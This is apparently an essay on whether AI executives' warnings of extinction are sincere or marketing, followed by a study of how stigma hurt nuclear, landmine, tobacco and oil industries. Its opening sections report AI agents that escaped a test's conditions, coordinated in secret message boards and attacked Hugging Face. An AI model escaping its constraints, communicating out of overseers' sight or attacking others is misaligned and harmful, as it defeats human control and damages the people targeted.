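On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who had trained models at the two firms for three years, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

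He also tried to explain why people who believe this carry on. At OpenAI, he thought, many had not really taken the danger to heart. At Anthropic they understood it well but were racing to get there first because they didn't expect anyone else to behave responsibly. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* draws on an interview he gave the *Wall Street Journal*. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and had found its efforts sincere. But he had come to think no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he suggested a temporary halt to improving the models might be necessary.

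The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was doing its best, "but we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That evening Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

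Hubinger's reply would make a strange advertisement. It might persuade a customer that the models are powerful, but the argument that careful people must build superintelligence first only works if they know what they are doing, and Hubinger had just said that they didn't yet. Critics and reporters also disagree about whose statement it was. The essayist Richard Seymour calls it officially sanctioned, while Stanciuc says it was unprompted.

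Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) gives his two reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and in July AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the conditions of a test and coordinated the attack over secret message boards. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly aligned swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

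His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, would work inside Anthropic with badges and company computers. They could publish what they found without its editorial control, although it could remove sensitive information.
- AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress. They would need the American government to exempt them from antitrust law.
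- Democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit for AI that improves itself, which Amodei compared to the treaties that limited nuclear missiles.

Infobae points out that Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that letting other people watch isn't slowing down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

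### Did the warnings come when the firms needed money?

Defenders of the executives have argued that the warnings aren't advertisements, because they don't peak during fundraising. Their best example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about AI's potential benefits that Amodei published while Anthropic was trying to raise a lot of money.

The argument looks weaker now than when it was made. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). Quartz thought the essay also read as a positioning statement. Anthropic raised money the following month, and again in May, soon after it announced Mythos. The September essay came out ten weeks before the company sold its shares to the public.

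But Anthropic now raises money so often that a warning published at a random time is likely to come shortly before it does. If we count the ten weeks before each of those three dates as suspicious, they cover 30 weeks of the year, or 58%. Three warnings published at random times would all fall in those weeks about one time in five (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.19). The timing therefore doesn't show whether Amodei's warnings are a sales strategy.

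People in finance didn't treat the September essay as good publicity. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks might lower the price they hoped for or postpone the sale. Altman said that OpenAI no longer planned to list its shares that year because, with so much happening on safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". He was probably teasing a rival, since OpenAI hadn't expected to be ready before 2027, but the joke depends on readers thinking that a safety scare is a bad time to sell shares. Brad Gerstner, whose fund had invested in Anthropic, replied that "the market knows how to price risk". He was reassuring people that the warning wouldn't hurt, which is a weaker claim than saying it would help.

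### What the costly acts show

An act is a costly signal of a belief only if it would be a bad bargain for someone who didn't hold the belief. Let C be what the act costs, B the private benefit the person or firm expects from it, and S the value they put on making a catastrophe less likely. Someone who fears the catastrophe will act if C is less than B + S. For someone who doesn't fear it, S is zero, so he will act only if C is less than B. The act is therefore evidence of fear only when

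B < C < B + S

A large cost proves nothing if the benefit is larger still.

Coxon's resignation does well on this test. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive no shares until they have been there for six. Someone who wanted to promote the company could have waited two months, collected his shares and posted the same message. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which would gain if alarm raised the value of every AI firm, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He may have wanted attention, but it is hard to believe that he wanted to sell Claude.

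Amodei's essay is weaker evidence of sincere concern, because a slowdown might suit Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on a race for the biggest models is the best sales pitch. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggests that a pause could give a firm time to make some profit before going public. A leading firm might have asked for a slowdown only to protect its lead.

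Admitting evaluators is riskiest for a firm with something to hide, so the promise is decent evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect them to find a scandal. It is weaker evidence about whether Amodei fears extinction. Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish the bank, but no such power backs the evaluators.

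Anthropic eventually slowed down on its own, delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. If that model would raise its annual revenue of $68 billion by a tenth, six weeks without the increase would cost about $0.8 billion, or about 0.05% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. The delay would therefore pay for itself if it made investors think even slightly better of the company. The serious risk is that a competitor might use the six weeks to overtake it, and an outsider can't put a figure on that.

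OpenAI gave up more visible sales in late September, when it withheld its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Singal mentions the decision in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. But OpenAI could still sell its existing models. It had also learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, and another such attack might have led to lawsuits and angered legislators. The decision shows that OpenAI took some danger seriously, though not necessarily the danger of extinction.

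So the companies' acts are weaker evidence than Coxon's. That doesn't mean the companies are cynical, because a firm whose leaders are frightened will also do things that happen to make money. The best evidence of what executives believe is probably still what they wrote before they had anything to sell, and what people such as Coxon have heard them say in private.

### A sincere warning can still sell

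The more careful critics no longer accuse anyone of lying. Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He objects that "the risk is the justification", because the firms use the risk to argue that careful people must build the technology first. The Italian magazine Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises the rest of his argument, which is that each alarm makes the firms look more powerful and more necessary, and draws attention away from low wages, data centres' use of water and energy, and fraud.

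Seymour also thinks the danger is a fantasy. In his view, a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. He thinks we describe the model's regular behaviour as pursuing a goal, then forget that this was a description and treat the goal as a cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. He sees the Hugging Face attack as programs doing what OpenAI had set them up to do, with their restrictions loosened for a test.

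Seymour may be right about the inner life of language models, but it doesn't follow that the danger is imaginary. A chess program can take your queen without wanting anything. Safety depends on whether a system's regular behaviour includes getting round obstacles, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got round several. Seymour's charge of hype requires the danger to be imaginary, because repeating a true claim isn't hype. If the danger is real, his remaining point is that fear gives the firms an excuse to hurry, which Coxon also believes.

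Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising". His argument doesn't require the danger to be imaginary. He says investors have paid for the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the species. A machine that could do that, he reasons, can surely handle some of your work emails. He considers the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not".

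Serazio's own research complicates this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, but not extinction. In such advertisements, AI organises book clubs and helps children write fan letters. He could answer that firms aim the commercials at consumers and the warnings at investors. That is reasonable, but he would then need evidence about investors, and those who explained their decisions in 2026 mostly talked about revenue.

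Smith thinks the message is a dreadful one for ordinary customers. He imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave company, whose ovens cook well but also paralyse your family and have a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race, and says he would show the man out and call the FBI.

An opinion article in Mint goes further than Serazio and suggests that the warnings are a deliberate strategy. It argues that publicists know bad news attracts more attention than good, and that AI leaders look responsible by admitting the risks first, like arsonists who volunteer as firefighters. The article even treats the $5 billion fine Facebook paid after the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an investment in its image as a powerful advertising platform. Facebook's advertisers may have been impressed, but if a warning, a scandal and a fine all count as advertising, no event could disprove the theory.

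### Newport's objection

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the motive makes no moral difference. In *Dear AI Companies* he accuses the firms of "doom trolling". He says that if they believe their products may kill everyone, they should stop at once and do everything they can to stop the other laboratories, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

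The comparison leaves out the firms' stated reason for continuing. Ford's customers would be safer if it stopped making the trucks, but if Anthropic stopped, its customers would use another firm's model, and a machine that escaped from that firm would kill them too. Suppose the race carries a 15% risk of extinction without Anthropic. If Anthropic's safety work would lower that to 12%, someone who sincerely fears extinction has a reason to stay, but if its presence makes everybody hurry and raises the risk to 18%, he should leave. Nobody knows the real numbers. Coxon objects that his former colleagues are far too confident about which case they are in, and that a private company shouldn't be making that bet for everyone else.

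Newport also wants the firms to behave like normal consumer companies by explaining the benefits of their tools and affirming that they have no intention of causing existential harm. This would spare people a lot of anxiety if the danger is imaginary, but if it is real, the public would know less about it and the danger would be no smaller. A reader of his blog replied that oil companies understood the risks of their product in the 1970s and went to great lengths to hide them.

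### What sincerity settles

If the executives are sincere, the first of the critics' three claims fails, at least as an accusation that they fake their fear to sell AI. It fails most clearly for Coxon and probably fails for Amodei. Altman is harder to judge because he has said such different things to different audiences. Critics may still fairly complain that a sincere executive picked a convenient moment to speak, but that is a complaint about timing. Karpf makes it when he observes that Amodei was very concerned, yet not concerned enough to delay his company's listing. He concludes that we can't rely on the industry to restrain itself even if its leaders are sincere.

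Evidence that a speaker is sincere does not refute the claim that warnings help the firms whatever the speaker intends, and may even strengthen it. Any weak firm can easily copy a warning, but it would find it much harder to produce a researcher who gives up his shares because the models frighten him. Giving up the shares is the best evidence that he is not advertising, and for the same reason it should also most impress someone deciding whether the technology is powerful.

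The sincerity of outside critics also doesn't settle whether they help the firms. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt but still objects that talk of doom inflates the claims of companies selling AI. Lovely accepts much of the danger and uses it to argue for taking power away from those companies. A reader convinced of the danger could buy their shares or write to a legislator, and we can't predict which from Coxon's or Hinton's honesty.

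## What turned opinion and money against other dangerous industries?

Before AI firms, other companies sold products that frightened people, including cigarettes, nuclear reactors, landmines and oil. Campaigners attacked some of these companies for the harm their products did and others for lying about that harm. Some became embarrassing to be associated with, while others with deadlier products kept their good reputations.

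### How a firm becomes stigmatized

Devers, Dewett and colleagues argue in *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (2009) that a stigma makes people stop judging a firm on its own record. They see it as just another of its kind and think they already know all about it. A bad reputation, by contrast, is based on a firm's own record, such as a builder's leaky roofs.

The process starts with one person, perhaps a supplier or a customer, who thinks the firm has violated values he takes for granted. He may see this as a lapse. If the harm was severe and the firm could have avoided it, he is more likely to conclude that the firm's values are bad throughout. People felt sympathy for companies with offices in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, but contempt for Union Carbide after gas from its plant at Bhopal killed thousands.

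Next he labels the firm and starts to vilify it. He picks out its faults, denies its good qualities and finds sinister meanings in what it did years ago. Others in his group may ignore him, but if enough of them accept the label, it spreads without further effort. Devers and her colleagues expect it to spread more easily when the accuser has high status and the group already shares the same values.

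Then people start to avoid the firm, partly because dealing with it may stigmatize them too. In the 1990s, more than half of the American charities that Philip Morris offered money refused the money. After the Enron fraud, clients left its auditor, Arthur Andersen, because they worried about how keeping the firm would look.

Devers and colleagues illustrate these propositions but don't test them. They also point out that a stigma usually stays within one group. For example, labour activists called Wal-Mart evil while many customers and financial analysts admired it.

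They count a firm's choice of industry as conduct, because nobody forced it to make cigarettes. This makes the contrast between danger and wrongdoing less sharp, since anyone who thinks it wrong to make a dangerous product will regard the danger as misconduct. The useful comparison is between firms that people condemn only for what they make and those condemned for deceit or recklessness.

Hudson (2008), in *Against all odds*, distinguishes event-stigma, which a firm can recover from, from core-stigma, which it can't. An oil company can apologise for a spill and dismiss the people responsible, but those steps wouldn't remove a tobacco company's stigma, because it comes from the product the company still sells. This suggests that portraying an industry as dangerous, if it works, does more lasting damage than accusing its firms of misconduct, and that it also affects firms that have behaved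 well.

Belonging to a stigmatized industry doesn't always hurt a company. *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations* (Vergne, 2012) studied arms makers between 1996 and 2007 and found that those with other lines of business attracted less disapproval, because the other business diluted people's attention. Boeing, for example, makes weapons, but passengers know it for airliners. *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries* (Durand and Vergne, 2015) found that an arms firm became more likely to sell assets in the industry after media attacks on itself or its peers.

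Industry insiders may react to bad publicity in the opposite way, by drawing closer together. *The Perverse Consequence of Firms' Negative Publicity in Stigmatized Industries* (Sadri, 2022) proposes that bad publicity makes a firm's chief executive more likely to join the boards of other firms in the industry, possibly because those firms' directors see the executive as one of their own.

### Apples and reactors

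Fear can turn people against a product quickly. In spring 1989 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could cause cancer. Kunreuther and Slovic say in *Coping with Stigma* (1999) that millions of people stopped buying apples and that growers claimed losses of more than $100 million. The evidence came from animals given enormous doses, and no study had shown that Alar caused cancer in people. The losses would have been greater if growers hadn't soon stopped using Alar.

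Kunreuther and Slovic apply "stigma" to any product, place or technology that people regard as unduly dangerous. This is looser than the sense in which a firm becomes shameful. Shoppers avoided apples because they feared cancer, not because they despised the growers. They could also easily buy pears instead.

Civil nuclear power is a harder test because people feared it for decades. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) describes surveys that asked 3,334 Americans what came to mind when they thought of an underground store for nuclear waste. They gave 10,000 answers. More than 56% were negative, and the most common were "dangerous", "danger" and "death". "Safe" came up 37 times. The median respondent would live no closer than 200 miles to such a store, twice the distance given for a chemical dump.

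In Nevada, where the government wanted to put the store, more than 90% of respondents who rated their first image as very negative said they would vote against the store. This doesn't prove that the images caused the opposition, because people who already opposed the plan might also think of more negative images.

Journalists and science-fiction writers warned that a careless experimenter could destroy the world before any nuclear reactor existed, according to an article from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. But these warnings didn't stigmatize radioactivity. Manufacturers put radium in tonics and face creams, and people associated its rays with miraculous cures as well as hideous deaths. Slovic, Flynn and Layman think the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the destructive associations dominant by linking the frightening images to reality. Even before the accident at Three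 Mile Island in 1979, Americans imagined a typical reactor accident as something like the aftermath of a nuclear war.

So people dreaded civil nuclear power before its first famous American accident, which is good evidence that danger alone can stigmatize a technology. But by the time Slovic and colleagues ran their surveys, the Department of Energy had also given people reasons to distrust it, so the surveys can't separate the effects of dread and distrust. The department's weapons plants had leaked waste for decades, and Americans had recently learned that one of them released large amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s. Slovic and colleagues compare the department to a bookkeeper who has embezzled once and can hardly regain trust through a hundred honest acts. About 68% of respondents nationally disagreed that the department could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly and fully.

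### Did the stigma stop reactors?

In *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, Piazza and Perretti (2015) studied 214 American reactors that electricity companies either finished or cancelled between 1970 and 2000, excluding those that courts or state governments had stopped. They measured stigma by the share of the previous three years' *New York Times* articles on nuclear power that were negative. Piazza read and classified about 5,700 articles himself.

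When that share rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the odds of cancellation rose by about 13%, enough to raise a 50% chance of cancellation to 53%. The effect was weaker when the newspaper published more about nuclear power, which Piazza and Perretti attribute to readers getting used to the subject. Companies that depended more on nuclear power were less likely to cancel reactors. *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (Piazza, 2016), a thesis that includes the study, is inconsistent about the direction of some of these effects, but its conclusions agree with *When Too Much Is Too Much*, Snoeren's summary for Bocconi University.

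The effect is small, and it may not all be due to stigma. Newspapers print negative articles when reactors run late and over budget, and these problems would lead a company to cancel a reactor regardless of public opinion. Piazza could estimate building costs for only 84 reactors, ten of which were cancelled. The cancelled ones cost about 8% more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few cancellations, the true difference could also be more than 25%.

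Three Mile Island mattered less to the American nuclear industry than people remember. Approvals for new reactors had stopped before the accident in 1979, and none were granted between 1978 and 2000. Companies completed 67 reactors between 1980 and 1989 and cancelled 39, but they had no newly approved reactors to build after those.

Public disapproval may have made regulators less favorable to the companies. *The Impact of Social Activism on Corporate Nonmarket Performance* examines requests that nuclear utilities made between 1970 and 1995 to raise their prices, and finds that companies did worse if protesters had targeted them. Its explanation is that politicians, and therefore regulators, depend on public support.

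Dread seems to stop a technology only where people can do without it and have some way to refuse it. The French had seen the same pictures of Hiroshima as Americans, but France built most of its reactors in these same years. It had little domestic oil or gas, and its central government could approve a reactor without asking every region. American opponents could go to state governments, local courts and regulators, and American companies could burn coal instead. American support for nuclear energy later rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025, according to Gallup. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to restart.

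### Nuclear weapons and landmines

Danger alone does not make a product shameful. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that some governments have wanted nuclear weapons for their prestige. He compared the weapons to national airlines and Olympic teams, which countries acquire because they think a proper modern state has them. His main example was France, where Charles de Gaulle saw the bomb as a mark of a great power.

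Sagan thought security and domestic politics explained other cases, and that the prestige of nuclear weapons could fade. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a new nuclear power risked looking like an outlaw. He thought this helped persuade Ukraine to give up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, though Ukraine also received money and security assurances. Ukraine's weapons were just as destructive as France's, but keeping them would have brought less prestige.

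But using nuclear weapons did become shameful. Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, studied American decisions from 1945 to the Gulf War of 1991 and found that leaders increasingly treated a nuclear attack as unthinkable, even against enemies that couldn't retaliate in kind. The public may be less opposed. In a 2013 experiment by Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans chose between nuclear and conventional strikes on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

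Governments that kept nuclear weapons gave up landmines, even though mines have killed far fewer people than a nuclear war would. A common estimate in the mid-1990s was that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992, and governments signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines in December 1997. The campaigners objected less to the weapon's power than to its harming soldiers and children alike. They could introduce a diplomat to a farmer who had lost a leg to a mine, sometimes years after the war had ended.

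Campaigners against antipersonnel mines also had a clear target, because the treaty covered one kind of simple device that a government either had or didn't. They could answer generals' objections by citing a 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which reviewed earlier wars and found little evidence that these mines had decided them. Nobody could credibly have made the same argument about nuclear deterrence to the Soviet Union in 1960.

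The stigma then spread from the weapon to its makers. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had helped to make mines or their parts, and 17 of them, including Motorola, promised not to do so again. Most had not broken the law or lied. But components for mines were a tiny part of Motorola's sales, so it gave up little revenue by making the promise. This fits Piazza and Perretti's finding that companies leave a stigmatized business more readily when they depend on it less.

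Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that may explode years later, followed a similar course. Norway's government pension fund excluded several makers in 2005, Belgium banned investment in such companies in 2007, and a treaty banning the weapons followed in 2008. Textron, an American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. By then it had lost sales as well as support, because the American government had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which was using the weapons in Yemen. Norway's fund also excluded several makers of nuclear weapons from 2006, but most large investors kept investing in them.

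Landmines are the best evidence that making a product can become shameful without proof that its makers deceived anyone. But the harm had already happened, and campaigners could photograph it. Governments have also set the shame aside when they feared an enemy. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of Russia.

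### Cigarettes before and after the documents

The cigarette companies lied about the dangers of smoking. In January 1954 they published a joint statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to put their customers' health above every other consideration. They then spent decades disputing evidence that smoking causes cancer. In 1969 a Brown & Williamson executive wrote in a memo that doubt was the company's product. In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress they didn't believe nicotine was addictive, and internal papers leaked the same year. Lawsuits forced the companies to release millions more pages, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had conspired to deceive the public.

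But Americans had been giving up cigarettes for thirty years before the leak. The Surgeon General published his report on smoking and health in 1964. About 42% of adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% in 1994, a fall of roughly 0.6 percentage points a year. By 2020 the figure was 12.5%, a fall of about 0.5 points a year, which was faster as a proportion of those still smoking. Taxes, advertising bans and rules against smoking indoors contributed in both periods, so these figures can't show how much either message achieved. But they make it hard to argue that warnings about danger were useless.

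Smokers could believe the warnings and quit to protect themselves without thinking badly of Philip Morris. Campaigners in the 1990s also wanted people to turn against the industry, and California was already paying for advertisements that attacked it.

In 1998 Lisa Goldman and Stanton Glantz reviewed the results of 186 focus groups that advertising agencies had run for California, Massachusetts and Michigan, with more than 1,500 children and adults. They compared eight kinds of anti-smoking message. The two that did best were that the industry manipulates people and that smoke harms those nearby. Warnings that smoking would harm smokers' long-term health, or that nobody would want to kiss them, did badly.

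In this review, warnings about second-hand smoke did as well as the charge of industry manipulation. Those warnings are about the product, though they concern victims who never chose to smoke, so the review doesn't prove that exposing an industry works better than warning about its product, as people often claim. Focus groups are also weak evidence, because people who say an advertisement is powerful may not change what they do. The agencies weren't neutral, and Glantz was a prominent opponent of the industry.

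The national "truth" campaign, which began in 2000, told teenagers that cigarette companies were manipulating them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues reported in 2005 that the share of American students who smoked fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. They compared places where teenagers were likely to have seen many of the advertisements with places where they were likely to have seen few, and concluded that the campaign caused about 22% of the fall. This equals about 1.6 percentage points, or some 300,000 fewer smokers.

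Cigarette prices had jumped after the companies' 1998 legal settlement with the states, and teenage smoking was already falling. Farrelly's group adjusted for prices and other programmes, but places that received fewer of the advertisements may have differed in ways the group didn't measure. The advertisements also mixed accusations against the companies with descriptions of the danger. In one of the best known, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's offices to represent the people cigarettes kill every day.

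Philip Morris ran its own campaign, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." In a 2002 study, Farrelly's group found that teenagers who had seen the "truth" advertisements were more hostile to the industry, but those who had seen Philip Morris's generally were not, and some of their answers were more favourable to it. Teenagers who remember a particular advertisement may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, Philip Morris may have improved its image by warning people about its own product.

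A 2006 experiment provides contrary evidence about the effect of exposing deceit. Cornelia Pechmann and Ellen Reibling randomly assigned about 1,700 Californian ninth-graders to watch a television programme with different sets of advertisements. Advertisements about young people with serious smoking-related diseases reduced most viewers' intentions to smoke and also turned them against the industry. Advertisements that attacked the industry did not significantly reduce intentions to smoke. The experiment measured intentions after a single viewing, not behaviour after a campaign, but random assignment removes the main weakness of the "truth" studies.

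Ruth Malone, Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero reviewed 60 studies in 2012 and concluded that attacks on the tobacco industry's conduct reduce smoking. Most studies of smoking rates and of whether people started smoking supported this, and people who had seen more of the message responded more. Results for some other outcomes were mixed, and the studies varied too much in design to combine into one figure. So exposing deceit probably helped, but the evidence doesn't show that it worked better than showing people the victims.

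The industry's lies were unusual because the companies told them together, through a joint statement and a joint research committee, so none of them could claim to be the honest one. When a single firm lies, its competitors can condemn it and take its customers. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on diesel emissions tests, but people didn't conclude that making cars was shameful, and Volkswagen sold a record number of vehicles the following year.

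### What the oil companies knew

Climate campaigners have adopted the charge made against tobacco companies, that they cast doubt on harms they knew about. In 2015 *Inside Climate News* and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Exxon's own scientists had understood global warming since about 1980, and that the company later paid for advertisements casting doubt on it. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared 187 of the company's documents. About 80% of the internal papers and scientific articles that took a position acknowledged that people were warming the planet. Only 12% of its newspaper advertorials acknowledged this, and 81% expressed doubt.

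ExxonMobil replied that the researchers had chosen documents to suit their conclusion. In 2019 it won a case in which New York State had accused it of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. Many other lawsuits about deception are still under way, and campaigners have not won a verdict comparable to the one against tobacco companies.

The campaign to get institutions to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies began before these reports. It spread through American universities in 2012, after the writer Bill McKibben argued that companies owned far more coal, oil and gas than anyone could safely burn. That argument, which is mainly about danger, was enough to start a movement. By 2024 more than 1,600 institutions had promised to sell at least some of their fossil-fuel investments. Together they managed about $40 trillion, including investments they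 didn't sell.

None of this has affected sales much. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Almost everyone who condemns Exxon also uses petrol or goods delivered by lorry, which makes it awkward to treat the company as an outcast. Flood victims can't tell how much of the water was due to climate change, let alone to one company.

### What stigma costs in money

Stigma costs a firm money if investors refuse to hold its shares at the usual price. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk tested this in 2009 with American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions held about 23% of these companies' shares, compared with 28% for similar companies, and pension funds were especially likely to stay away. Hong and Kacperczyk left out arms makers because it wasn't clear that Americans thought arms sinful.

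Between 1965 and 2006 the "sin" shares earned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than comparable shares, or roughly 3 points a year. This may sound like a reward for sin, but it is how a boycott would look. If some investors won't buy a share, its price must fall until others expect a high enough return to take their place. For a company whose dividend grows steadily,

price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

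A share with a $1 dividend that grows by 3% a year is worth $20 if investors require a return of 8%. If stigma makes them require 9%, the share is worth $16.67, or 17% less.

Shame may not explain all of the extra return. Hong and Kacperczyk themselves mention that these companies are more likely to be sued, and investors want compensation for that risk. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued in 2017 that the extra return disappears after accounting for the companies' high profits and low investment, which go with high returns in other industries too.

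A low share price mostly hurts a company that needs to sell new shares. Tobacco companies had plenty of cash and often bought back their own shares, so a low price even helped them. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton calculated that investors willing to hold American tobacco shares earned 14.6% a year from 1900 to 2014, against 9.6% for the whole market. The same stigma would hurt a business much more if it had to raise billions of dollars every year.

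In a 2013 report for Oxford University, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury similarly expected a divestment campaign to hurt fossil-fuel companies more through stigma than through share sales. University endowments and public pension funds held perhaps $240 billion to $600 billion of fossil-fuel shares. If they sold everything, other investors would probably buy the shares without a large fall in prices. Stigma, however, can frighten off customers, suppliers, staff and governments. Restrictive laws followed almost every earlier campaign reviewed in the report, including those over tobacco and South Africa. Governments might have passed some of those laws anyway, since the same change in opinion can lead to both a campaign and a law.

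Criticism can also move share prices directly. *The disparate economic outcomes of stigma* (Sadri, Piazza and colleagues, 2023) linked media condemnation of arms producers between 1998 and 2016 to their stock-market returns. Criticism tended to lower returns more when the critics had recognized authority over the subject. Charities and the press had that authority over harmful behaviour, politicians over illegal behaviour, and investors over unethical associations. If that is right, charities are most effective when they talk about victims and leave accusations of lawbreaking to politicians.

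Firms in stigmatized industries may also have to pay their staff more. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski found in 2018 that chief executives of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies earned more than those of comparable companies. They interpret the difference as compensation for the personal drawbacks of the job. This means a stigmatized industry can still hire if it can afford the higher pay.

### Which conditions recur

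| Product | Harm people could see | Substitute | Proof of concealment | What suffered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Few deaths, but vivid images from the bomb | Coal, gas and oil | Some, mainly at military plants | New reactors |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None for deterrence | Not important to the taboo | Use, more than possession |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Injured civilians, often after the war | Other weapons | Not needed | Use, trade and manufacture |
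| Cigarettes | Sick smokers and bystanders | Not smoking | Internal documents and a court ruling | Smoking and the firms' good name |
| Fossil fuels | Floods and heat with many causes | Growing but incomplete | Internal documents | Standing with some investors |

Of the dangerous industries, landmine and cigarette makers were the most clearly disgraced. Campaigners against both could show people the victims, identify the product to blame, and ask society to give up something it could manage without. Proof that tobacco companies had concealed the harm strengthened the case against them, but landmine campaigners succeeded without such proof, and few people have stopped buying oil despite similar proof against oil companies. The size of the danger seems to matter least, since otherwise nuclear weapons makers would have been disgraced before landmine makers.

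Five products are too few to establish a rule, and people remember these campaigns partly because they achieved something. The car industry is a useful check. By the mid-1960s about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. So the campaigners had visible victims, a product everybody could identify and a company caught behaving disgracefully.

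Congress passed a safety law within months, and cars became much safer. But graduates kept going to work for General Motors, and their parents were proud of them. Most American families owned a car and couldn't easily get to work without one, so they wanted the manufacturers to behave better but didn't want them to disappear.

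## What damages AI firms more, fear of the technology or evidence of misconduct?

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, but most don't trust the companies that make them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Some 40% thought AI would be bad for society over the next twenty years, while 16% thought it would be good. The survey also found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

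That last figure was also 59% in 2024, because a rise in distrust among Democrats, from 59% to 65%, offset a fall among Republicans, from 60% to 53%. The technology is equally dangerous to both parties, so these shifts probably have more to do with politics than with danger.

Later surveys found as much distrust or more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

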